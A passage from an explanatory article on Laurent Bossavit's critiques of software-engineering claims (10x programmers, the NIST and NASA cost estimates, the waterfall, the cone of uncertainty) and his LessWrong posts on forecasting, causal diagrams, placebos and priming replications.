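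He also argued that no study had ever contradicted the claim. It is hard to see how one could, since a large enough group will nearly always contain somebody very slow. His better argument was that if individuals do differ a lot, a researcher who compares two methods with two small groups may only be measuring who was in each group. He applied this to XP, which Bossavit had spent years promoting. He never accepted the claims based on its showcase project at Chrysler, because Kent Beck, Ron Jeffries and Martin Fowler all worked on it.

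William Nichols, who also worked on the 2016 study of delayed defects, examined whether the same people are fast every time. He analysed records from 494 students who had each written the same ten programs, and reported in a 2019 article that roughly half of the variation in effort came from individuals doing better on some programs than on others. The students were following a training course, so the result may not apply to experienced staff. Still, it suggests that a single timed task, like those in most of the older studies, overstates how much people differ in general. There is good evidence that programmers differ a lot on a given task, but much weaker evidence for a fixed tenfold difference between people that an employer could hire for.

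### From fourteen developers to $59.5 billion

In 2014 Bossavit asked, "Can we bury the NIST study once and for all now?" The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, had commissioned the study, which put the cost of poor software testing to the American economy at $22.2 to $59.5 billion a year. He complained that people repeat this figure as undisputed fact, when anyone who read the document carefully would at least call it an estimate.

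The original report, NIST's *The Economic Impacts of Inadequate Infrastructure for Software Testing* (2002), covers two parts of the economy. The contractor, RTI, questioned ten software developers and 179 users in the car and aerospace industries, and four developers and 98 users in financial services.

To estimate the developers' share, RTI asked how long bugs take to fix and where teams find them. In the first group, an average bug took 3.9 hours to fix. If teams found every bug in the stage where it arose, the average would be 2.4 hours, a saving of 38.3%. RTI applied that percentage to the yearly cost of a software tester, about $138,000, and got a loss of about $53,000 per tester. The financial developers' answers gave about $76,000, and a weighted average was $69,945. No official count of testers existed, so RTI assumed that programmers spend 10% of their time on testing and debugging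 and software engineers 35%, equivalent to 302,450 full-time testers.

To estimate the users' share, RTI calculated what bugs cost per employee in each of the two sectors, then multiplied those figures by total employment in manufacturing and services.

| Group | Number | Cost per head, all bugs found at once | Total | Saving per head, feasible improvements | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers | 302,450 | $69,945 | $21.2bn | $34,964 | $10.6bn |
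| Manufacturing and construction workers | 25.0m | $459 | $11.5bn | $135 | $3.4bn |
| Service workers | 74.1m | $362 | $26.9bn | $112 | $8.3bn |
| All (from unrounded figures) | | | $59.5bn | | $22.2bn |

The two numbers therefore measure different things. The larger, $59.5 billion, is the extra cost of bugs compared with a world in which developers catch every bug in the stage where they make it. The smaller, $22.2 billion, is the saving from better tools that developers thought possible, with half as many bugs reaching users. NIST nevertheless calls the pair a range in its summary, and Bossavit quotes it as one in his post. The study doesn't give a margin of error for either number, though readers will naturally take the range as one.

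Bossavit told Glitch, without naming NIST, that some estimates of this kind come from people who telephone a very small sample of developers and ask for their opinions, which he called "not credible at all". His criticism is fair to the developers' share, because the $21.2 billion is based on answers from only fourteen companies, and the $10.6 billion also depends on what they imagined better tools would do. It is less fair to the users' share. RTI telephoned 976 car and aerospace companies to recruit them, and the 179 that completed the online questionnaire employed over a third of the workers in those industries.

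The extrapolation is a bigger weakness. The service figure, nearly half the total, applies the per-employee cost of payment software bugs at banks and credit unions to every shop assistant in the country. NIST admits that the two sectors make up 5% of the economy, that the user costs have "a relatively high degree of uncertainty", and that the national totals are approximations meant mainly to illustrate the scale. It also lists omissions that would raise the total, including government, households and software whose failure can kill people.

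At least one number in the study can't be right as printed. A table gives an average cost of $4,018,588 for each *minor* bug at car and aerospace firms, and the firms that had such bugs reported about 70 a year. Minor bugs would then cost each of those firms about $280 million a year, a fifth of the average respondent's sales. RTI's cost per employee for large car firms implies less than $2 million for a firm of average size, so the label is probably wrong.

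The $59.5 billion figure was repeated without its caveats, which are in the last two pages of the main text. The introduction to Linda Hayes's trade column *Real Money* cited the figure with the comment, "How's that for proof that software testers perform a vital service?"

### NASA's $1.6 billion

The second estimate comes from NASA's independent verification and validation (IV&V) facility, which checks other teams' software. In its 2006 report, the facility credited IV&V with reducing the risk of rework by $1.6 billion that year, close to a tenth of NASA's budget. Aleksis Tulonen, a reader of *Leprechauns*, spotted the claim, and Bossavit criticised it in detail in a LessWrong post, *Rocket science and big money*.

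The calculation starts with the 490 serious problems, or "issues", that IV&V staff had found at the requirements stage of Space Shuttle work and the 304 they had found at that stage in science missions. NASA assumed that a defect costs 200 times as much to fix in operation as at the requirements stage, so it multiplied these 794 issues by 200 to get 158,800 (Bossavit's post has 158,000). With smaller multipliers for later phases, the weighted total came to 186,505. NASA divided that by the 2,239 issues found in all phases and got 83. It treated 83 as the return on each dollar spent and multiplied it by IV&V's staff budget of $19 million to get $1.6 billion.

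The multiplier comes from the same defect-cost claim, and the result depends heavily on it. Issues from the requirements stage are about a third of the total but account for 85% of the weighted sum. Bossavit accepted the multiplier for the sake of argument, since NASA was relying on what most of the field believed in 2006.

He disputed the next step. At best, 83 is the cost of fixing an average issue late divided by the cost of fixing it early. To calculate a saving from that ratio, NASA would also need to know what an early fix costs, which the report doesn't give. The $19 million pays for finding issues, while other engineers fix them. Suppose IV&V finds 500 issues in a year, and each costs 83 times as much to fix late as early. If an early fix costs $100 and a late one $8,300, finding the issues early saves $4.1 million, which is less than the $19 million spent on IV&V. If an early fix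 costs $10,000, the saving is $410 million.

Bossavit also objected to NASA's assumption that, without IV&V, every one of these issues would have survived until the software was in use. He calculated that if the project's own engineers had caught each issue one phase later, the ratio would drop below 3 to 1. By NASA's own method, that would reduce the $1.6 billion figure to less than $57 million. His point was that the result depends heavily on the assumption chosen, and he did not claim that his own was better.

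Bossavit had also argued, as a side point, that dividing issues by issues breaks the rules of physical units. He rewrote that passage after a commenter pointed out that dollars divided by dollars has no unit either. Another commenter asked what use it was to know that someone at NASA had once made an arithmetic error. Bossavit replied that big numbers from famous institutions work like schoolyard bullying, and that outsiders can often check them with arithmetic. He was right in this case, since his objection doesn't depend on data from NASA and nobody in the thread answered it.

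### The crisis, the waterfall and the cone

Three other chapters deal with ideas that are harder to test. Bossavit told Glitch that the term "software crisis" dates from a 1968 conference and helped justify the new discipline of software engineering. He thought that after more than forty years of supposed crisis, things were "not going so bad".

In the waterfall chapter, Bossavit examines the reputation of Winston Royce's 1970 article as the origin of the process. He disputes the claim by some Agile writers that Royce was attacking the idea. They quote Royce's warning that it "is risky and invites failure", but Bossavit points out that the same sentence begins "I believe in this concept", and that the warning applies to a version with no way of going back a step. This is good evidence that Bossavit would correct his own side. He also found diagrams of step-by-step development from as early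 as 1956. Almost nobody outside Royce's employer, TRW, cited the article until Boehm had it reprinted for a conference in 1987.

Peter Ladkin, a specialist in system safety, disputed parts of both histories in a mailing-list review, *Bossavit's Leprechauns book* (Ladkin, 2018). He recalled that Royce's waterfall was already well known when he entered the field in 1985, two years before he presented a paper at the 1987 conference. Both accounts may be true, because citation counts don't measure what people teach and talk about. Ladkin had better evidence on the crisis. He read the book as suggesting that people barely used the term at the 1968 conference, and replied that "crisis" appears a dozen times in the proceedings.

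The "cone of uncertainty" is a diagram in which early estimates may be wrong by a factor of four in either direction and the error shrinks steadily as the project advances. Bossavit used to draw it for his students, but stopped in the middle of a class when he realised he couldn't explain what it showed. He found a footnote in Boehm's 1981 book saying that Boehm had set the ranges "subjectively". Luiz Laranjeira then described them as empirically validated in a 1990 paper, which McConnell cited as research. The cone's shape is also odd, since it makes early finishes as likely as late ones. The question remains open, because Bossavit lists in a later note two supposed validations, from Boehm's colleagues and from NASA, that he had not followed up for the book.

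### How readers received the book

Bossavit told Glitch that reactions to the book ranged from "why does that matter?" to "a kind of violent denial", and that a small group found it an eye-opener. Published reviews were mostly favourable. Adam Tornhill, who writes about software and psychology, recalled in *Book Reviews* that he used to read research papers three or four times but had never scrutinised them as closely as Bossavit did. *"The Leprechauns of Software Engineering" Book Writeup* (2015) stressed that the book calls the data flimsy without saying that the ideas are wrong. More than ten years after the book came out, the software-testing researcher Alex Groce called it a recent classic. Groce thought its main use was teaching readers when to trust an authority, but he disagreed with its closing call for a new kind of research. He welcomed methods from the social and cognitive sciences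 but saw no reason to abandon the existing ones.

The engineers on Ladkin's mailing list were less impressed. Ladkin agreed with Bossavit that the claims were unproven, but thought the useful material would fit in a six-page paper. He knew that large differences between programmers exist, because he had once used a program that someone else wrote in 60 hours and that would have taken him about four months. A manager bidding for a project needs some number. Ten is a reasonable guess, since two is too low and 2,000 is absurd, though five might turn out to be more helpful.

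That is a sensible way to use a guess, as long as everyone knows it is one. A manager who thinks ten is a rough guess will change it when the team's own records show a different number, but one who thinks decades of research support it may distrust the records. On the Ruby Rogues podcast, Bossavit recommended that teams use their own records to look for "local truths", such as what causes most of the bugs in their project.

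In the same thread, Olwen Morgan (2018) objected that "not true" and "not proven" are different, and that good trials are difficult and expensive. Bossavit agrees with the first point and says so repeatedly. The second explains why the evidence is poor but does not make it better. Morgan also demanded, more fairly, that anyone who dismisses a study document the flaws in its methods. Bossavit did that for NASA's calculation, but when he first attacked the 10x studies he had not opened all of them.

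## Forecasting, causality and psychology on LessWrong

LessWrong is an online forum whose members try to reason more accurately, largely by studying probability and the mistakes people tend to make. It grew out of essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, so AI is also a regular subject.

The twenty latest posts listed under Bossavit's user name, Morendil, run from March 2011 to October 2017, nine of them from 2012. Besides the posts on defect costs and on NASA, they include practical help, threads where members could boast about their month, and many links. Three of the links concern AI: an article on the "myth" of Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, an interview with Yudkowsky by the mathematician John Baez, and Universal Paperclips, a game about making paperclips. Sharing these links doesn't mean Bossavit endorsed them. He appears to have made no public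 statement on AI risk, and none from 2023 to 2026 on language models in programming.

Bossavit gave practical help to members who wanted to improve the site's code. They could already use a virtual machine, a ready-made copy of the site that runs on one's own computer, but he disliked having to use it without knowing how it had been put together. In *Hacking Less Wrong made easy* (2012) he offered a version that builds itself from a list of instructions anyone can read and change. He thought software development should capture knowledge, and not depend on the "intransmissible wisdom of remote elders". One reader couldn't get the installer to work and gave up.

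### Tools for forecasting

Bossavit's longest piece of advice on LessWrong came out of his participation in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting contest led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers. The project asked volunteers to estimate the probabilities of world events and was funded by IARPA, a research agency for American intelligence. Bossavit applied after seeing an announcement on the forum. In the first season, from summer 2011 to spring 2012, he placed fifth on his team, which itself had modest results.

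That October, Bossavit wrote up what he had learned, publishing *Raising the forecasting waterline (part 1)* and, three days later, *Raising the forecasting waterline (part 2)*. The "waterline" is the general standard of competence. He thought it was low enough in forecasting that a novice with a few good habits could do fairly well.

When forecasting, Bossavit starts with a deliberate bias towards the status quo. Contest questions tend to be about whatever is in the news, which makes change look more likely than it is. One question was whether Marine Le Pen would drop out of the French presidential race before 10 April 2012. Few people who start a presidential campaign abandon it before the vote, so he began with a low probability and looked for reasons to raise it. One reason was that her party always complained of trouble collecting the endorsements a candidate needs, but this had kept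 its candidate out only once, in 1981. He scored well, and credited this more to being French than to skill. In a later reply he limited the rule to short periods, because over a long enough time nearly everything changes.

He also checks each forecast by considering the opposite outcome. If an event has a 75% chance, its opposite must have 25%, and the forecaster should be able to imagine how the opposite could happen. Some of his team-mates gave a 75% chance that the United Nations would register more than 250,000 Syrian refugees by April 2013. The count was rising by one or two thousand a day and passed that number six months early. Shortly before it did, someone entered 91%, which still left almost a one in ten chance that the flow would suddenly stop. Bossavit suspected that people were turning "I'm pretty sure" into a fairly high number without thinking about the remaining probability.

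For numerical questions, Bossavit recommends starting from the frequencies in a reference class, a set of similar past cases. In late September 2012, entrants in the contest had to forecast how much the United Nations food price index would change that month. In about a year of monthly changes, he found four as large as 3% and one month with no change, so he gave small changes a probability of about two in three and "no change" about one in twelve. He rounded these into a first forecast, then moved ten percentage points from falls to rises because of a drought in the United States.

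The index rose by less than 3%. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between each outcome's forecast probability and its result, which is 1 if the outcome happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better.

| Change in the index | First forecast | Final forecast | What happened | Squared gap, final forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up 3% or more | 15% | 20% | 0 | 0.0400 |
| Up less than 3% | 30% | 35% | 1 | 0.4225 |
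| Down less than 3% | 30% | 25% | 0 | 0.0625 |
| Down more than 3% | 15% | 10% | 0 | 0.0100 |
| No change | 10% | 10% | 0 | 0.0100 |
| Total | | | | 0.545 |

His first forecast would have scored 0.635, and giving every outcome 20% would have scored 0.8. Using past data and adjusting for the drought both helped, though one month can't show that the drought adjustment was sound. Three of the nine forecasters did better than he did.

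### Changing a forecast

The second part is mostly about how to respond to news. Bossavit advises writing down in advance what would change your mind. In September 2012 he gave a 90% chance that Colombia's government and the FARC rebels would start official talks before the new year, and noted that he would lower it if the meeting planned for 8 October was delayed. It was, and he lowered his estimate to 75%. He thought that without the note he might have dismissed the delay as minor.

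He did worse with the euro. In July he had given a 90% chance that it would fall below $1.20 by the end of the year. It stayed strong, but he lowered his estimate only to 80% and then 70% before admitting that he no longer believed the forecast. He recognised this as the sunk cost fallacy, in which past losses distort a new decision, and advised treating an old forecast as if somebody else had made it.

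The arithmetic supports him. For yes/no questions Bossavit squares only the gap for "yes", so scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. A fellow contestant pointed out that the project also added the gap for "no", which doubles every score. Suppose he now believed the euro had a 30% chance of falling that far. His expected score would be 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21 if he entered 30%, and 0.3 × 0.01 + 0.7 × 0.81 = 0.57 if he stayed at 90%. Statisticians call the Brier score "proper" because an honest probability always gives the lowest expected score.

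Bossavit used a loophole in the contest's scoring. The contest scored each forecast daily and averaged those scores over the days until the question closed. When government forces were about to attack the Somali town of Kismayo, he put the chance of its capture at 90%, higher than he believed it was. If the town fell quickly, the question would close and the 90% forecast would determine nearly all of his score. If the attack failed, he could switch to "no", and several weeks of better daily scores would dilute the mistake.

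A forecaster might give the attack a 75% chance of success within three days, and expect the question to stay open for thirty days if it fails. A wrong opening forecast would then count for only a tenth of the average score. If the later "no" forecasts score close to zero, the best opening forecast is about 97%. Bossavit conceded that this can feel a little like cheating. It also means the forecast no longer records what the forecaster believed.

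That record matters for calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Suppose someone gives 90% to each of 100 events and 70 of them happen. The average score is 0.25, the same as for someone who always answers 50%. Saying 70% each time would have scored 0.21, so overconfidence added 0.04, the square of the gap between 90% and 70%. But even a well-calibrated forecaster who says 70% every time can't tell which 30 events will fail. Bossavit had been working on his own calibration before the contest, but the two posts give individual forecasts and a team ranking and don't report how often his 90% forecasts came true.

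Another problem with forecasts about oneself is that they can affect the outcome. A reader asked when the second part would appear, and Bossavit gave a 45% chance that it would be the next day. He then stayed up until three in the morning to finish a draft, partly for the pleasure of hitting his estimate.

### What the Good Judgment Project found

The Good Judgment Project won the tournament, which ran until 2015. Kokotajlo (2019) reviews the results in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. About an hour of training in probability, reference classes and common biases improved accuracy in all four years, which supports Bossavit's view that a few basics help a lot. When trained participants tagged the principles behind their forecasts, only the use of comparison classes was associated with significantly better results. The best forecasters also spent more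 time deliberating and updated their forecasts more.

This support is less independent than it looks. Bossavit had learned about reference classes from the project's training, and he began noting what would change his mind after feedback from its staff, so he was partly passing on advice that the researchers later tested. The status quo rule came from a blog post by another contestant, Paul Hewitt, and Kokotajlo reports no separate test of it. In an earlier tournament of Tetlock's, simple trend extrapolations beat all the human experts. That result favours simple rules, but extending a trend is different from expecting no change, as the Syrian refugee count shows.

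Bossavit wrote that probability estimates in steps of 5% were precise enough, except near 0% and 100%. A reader objected that going from 90% to 95% halves the chance of being wrong, while going from 50% to 55% hardly matters. Bossavit answered that the Brier score penalises such errors only lightly. Kokotajlo first reported that rounding to the nearest 5% had made the top forecasters less accurate, then added that the correct figure might be 10%, which would make Bossavit's steps about right.

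He and Tetlock differ more clearly on breaking a question into parts, which Tetlock recommends and Bossavit didn't find useful. Bossavit's example was whether a Russian court would reduce the sentence of any member of the band Pussy Riot. The court freed one member because guards had thrown her out of the cathedral before she could take her guitar from its case. Bossavit had never seen that detail in the news, and thought a more detailed forecast would have assumed knowledge he lacked. Breaking up a question probably helps only when the forecaster knows something about the parts.

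### A causal diagram of project failure

A forecast records a belief before anyone knows the outcome. In *Causal diagrams and software engineering* (March 2012), Bossavit proposed the same safeguard for surveys of software projects.

A causal diagram shows each variable as a point, with an arrow from each cause to its effect. *Causal Diagrams and Causal Models*, another LessWrong introduction, uses a survey in which people who exercise less weigh more. Lack of exercise may cause weight gain, or heavier people may find exercise less rewarding. Both explanations fit the correlation, but their arrows point in opposite directions.

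Bossavit asked whether software projects fail mainly because of poor requirements, the descriptions of what a program must do. A handbook from the Fraunhofer institute listed this claim as its first "law". People often support it with the Chaos Report, a Standish Group survey that he and his co-authors had cited in 2002. The survey asked IT executives, after their projects had ended, what had caused the result.

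He separates four variables: the actual quality of the requirements, the actual outcome, and what the executive reports about each. The "law" requires that the actual quality of the requirements affect the actual outcome. But the survey measures only the reports, and the actual outcome may also affect what executives report about the requirements, since an executive whose project has failed has a good reason to blame the people who wrote them.

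Suppose 100 projects fail and 100 succeed, and half of each group had poor requirements, so the requirements made no difference. If executives blame the requirements in 80 of the failures and complain about them in only 20 of the successes, the survey will show a strong correlation produced entirely by blame. Bossavit showed that the survey could not rule this out, however many executives answered it, though he didn't prove that it had happened.

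His remedy was to ask executives, at the start of a project and again at the end, whether they thought the requirements were complete enough. The early answer can't depend on an outcome that hasn't happened yet. A reader replied that nobody knows what is wrong with the requirements until well into the project, so the early answer may be worthless. The reader suggested also asking the people who had supplied the requirements, who would probably blame someone else. Asking early also doesn't rule out a common cause. A disorganised company may write bad requirements and also manage its programmers badly, so bad requirements and bad outcomes would go together even if the requirements did no harm.

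### Placebos

In his September 2012 post *Fallacies of reification*, Bossavit also distinguished between what people report and what happened to them. To reify something is to treat a name as if it were a thing. Bossavit thought people do this with "the placebo effect" when they credit an inactive pill with every improvement in the group that took it. Some patients would have recovered anyway. Others joined the trial on an unusually bad day, or reported less pain because they expected to feel less. He preferred the name "control response", which doesn't imply that the pill did anything.

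Most drug trials have no untreated group, so they can't separate the effect of a placebo from improvement that would have happened anyway. If patients join a trial with pain of 8 out of 10, and a week later the placebo group averages 5 and an untreated group averages 5.5, the placebo accounts for only about half a point of the three-point drop.

Readers raised good objections. One pointed out that naloxone, a drug that blocks opioids, can also block pain relief from a placebo, which suggests a real chemical change in the body. Another argued that feeling less pain is the same as having less pain. Bossavit accepted that expectation affects pain, but not that it restores function. In an acupuncture study he cited, patients felt better but their grip was no stronger. After a reader complained about his opening line, he softened it to say that there is "a lot less" to the placebo effect than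 most people think.

He was at his best on the claim that placebo injections work better than placebo pills. Wikipedia cited a 1961 study in which the injection had a statistically significant effect and the pill did not, but this doesn't mean the difference between them was significant. If an injection lowers blood pressure by 10 points and a pill by 6, each with a standard error of 4, only the injection passes the usual test. But the difference is 4 points with a standard error of almost 6, which could easily be chance. He was weaker on coloured pills, arguing that if red pills woke people up, we would eat strawberries instead of drinking coffee. He provisionally withdrew this argument when a reader explained that coffee could have a stronger effect.

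The best evidence for his position predates the post. Asbjørn Hróbjartsson and Peter Gøtzsche published three reviews of trials that compared a placebo with no treatment, the last covering more than 200 trials. They found little benefit except perhaps in a few conditions, mostly pain, according to a summary on Slate Star Codex, a psychiatrist's blog. A commenter on another LessWrong post, *Why I don't believe in the placebo effect*, objected that pooling such different trials may hide an effect that depends on how doctors deliver the treatment. The debate continued in 2025 in *Could the placebo effect be bullshit?*, a Clearer Thinking podcast episode. Bossavit's revised claim has held up well, but his original one was too strong, at least for pain.

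### The slow walkers

In March 2012 Bossavit posted a link about an experiment he had been using to explain priming, the idea that a word or image can influence what people do next without their noticing. John Bargh and colleagues had reported in 1996 that students walked more slowly after unscrambling sentences containing words about old age. Doyen, Klein and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Behavioral Priming* (2012) with more people and automatic timing, and found no effect. In a second experiment they varied what the experimenters expected, and participants slowed down only when the experimenters expected them to. Bossavit enjoyed the irony that the priming had worked on the researchers. He also noticed how much of Bargh's reply attacked the journal's business model.

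A commenter defended the original, arguing that most of the theory came from computer tasks that measure reaction times, so it didn't depend on the corridor experiment. The commenter added that Bargh's article contained two versions of the experiment with the same result, which made luck a less likely explanation.

Replication Index's *Elderly Priming* (2026) gives reasons to doubt the second point. Each version had only 30 participants, and the reported effects were very large, at 1.04 and 0.79 standard deviations. In 1998 a Dutch team had found effects of only 0.25 and 0.29, neither significant, but presented its work as a discovery about when priming reverses. Pooling the studies available in 2012 and correcting for unpublished failures gives an effect of about 0.42, and the range of uncertainty just includes zero. If the true effect were that size, an experiment on 30 people would reach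 significance about one time in five, and two in a row would do so about one time in 25.

One failed replication could not settle the question in 2012, and Bossavit didn't claim that it had. The later evidence is much worse for Bargh. In a 2023 analysis of behavioural priming in general, the studies with plans registered in advance, most of them replications, had an average effect of 0.02.
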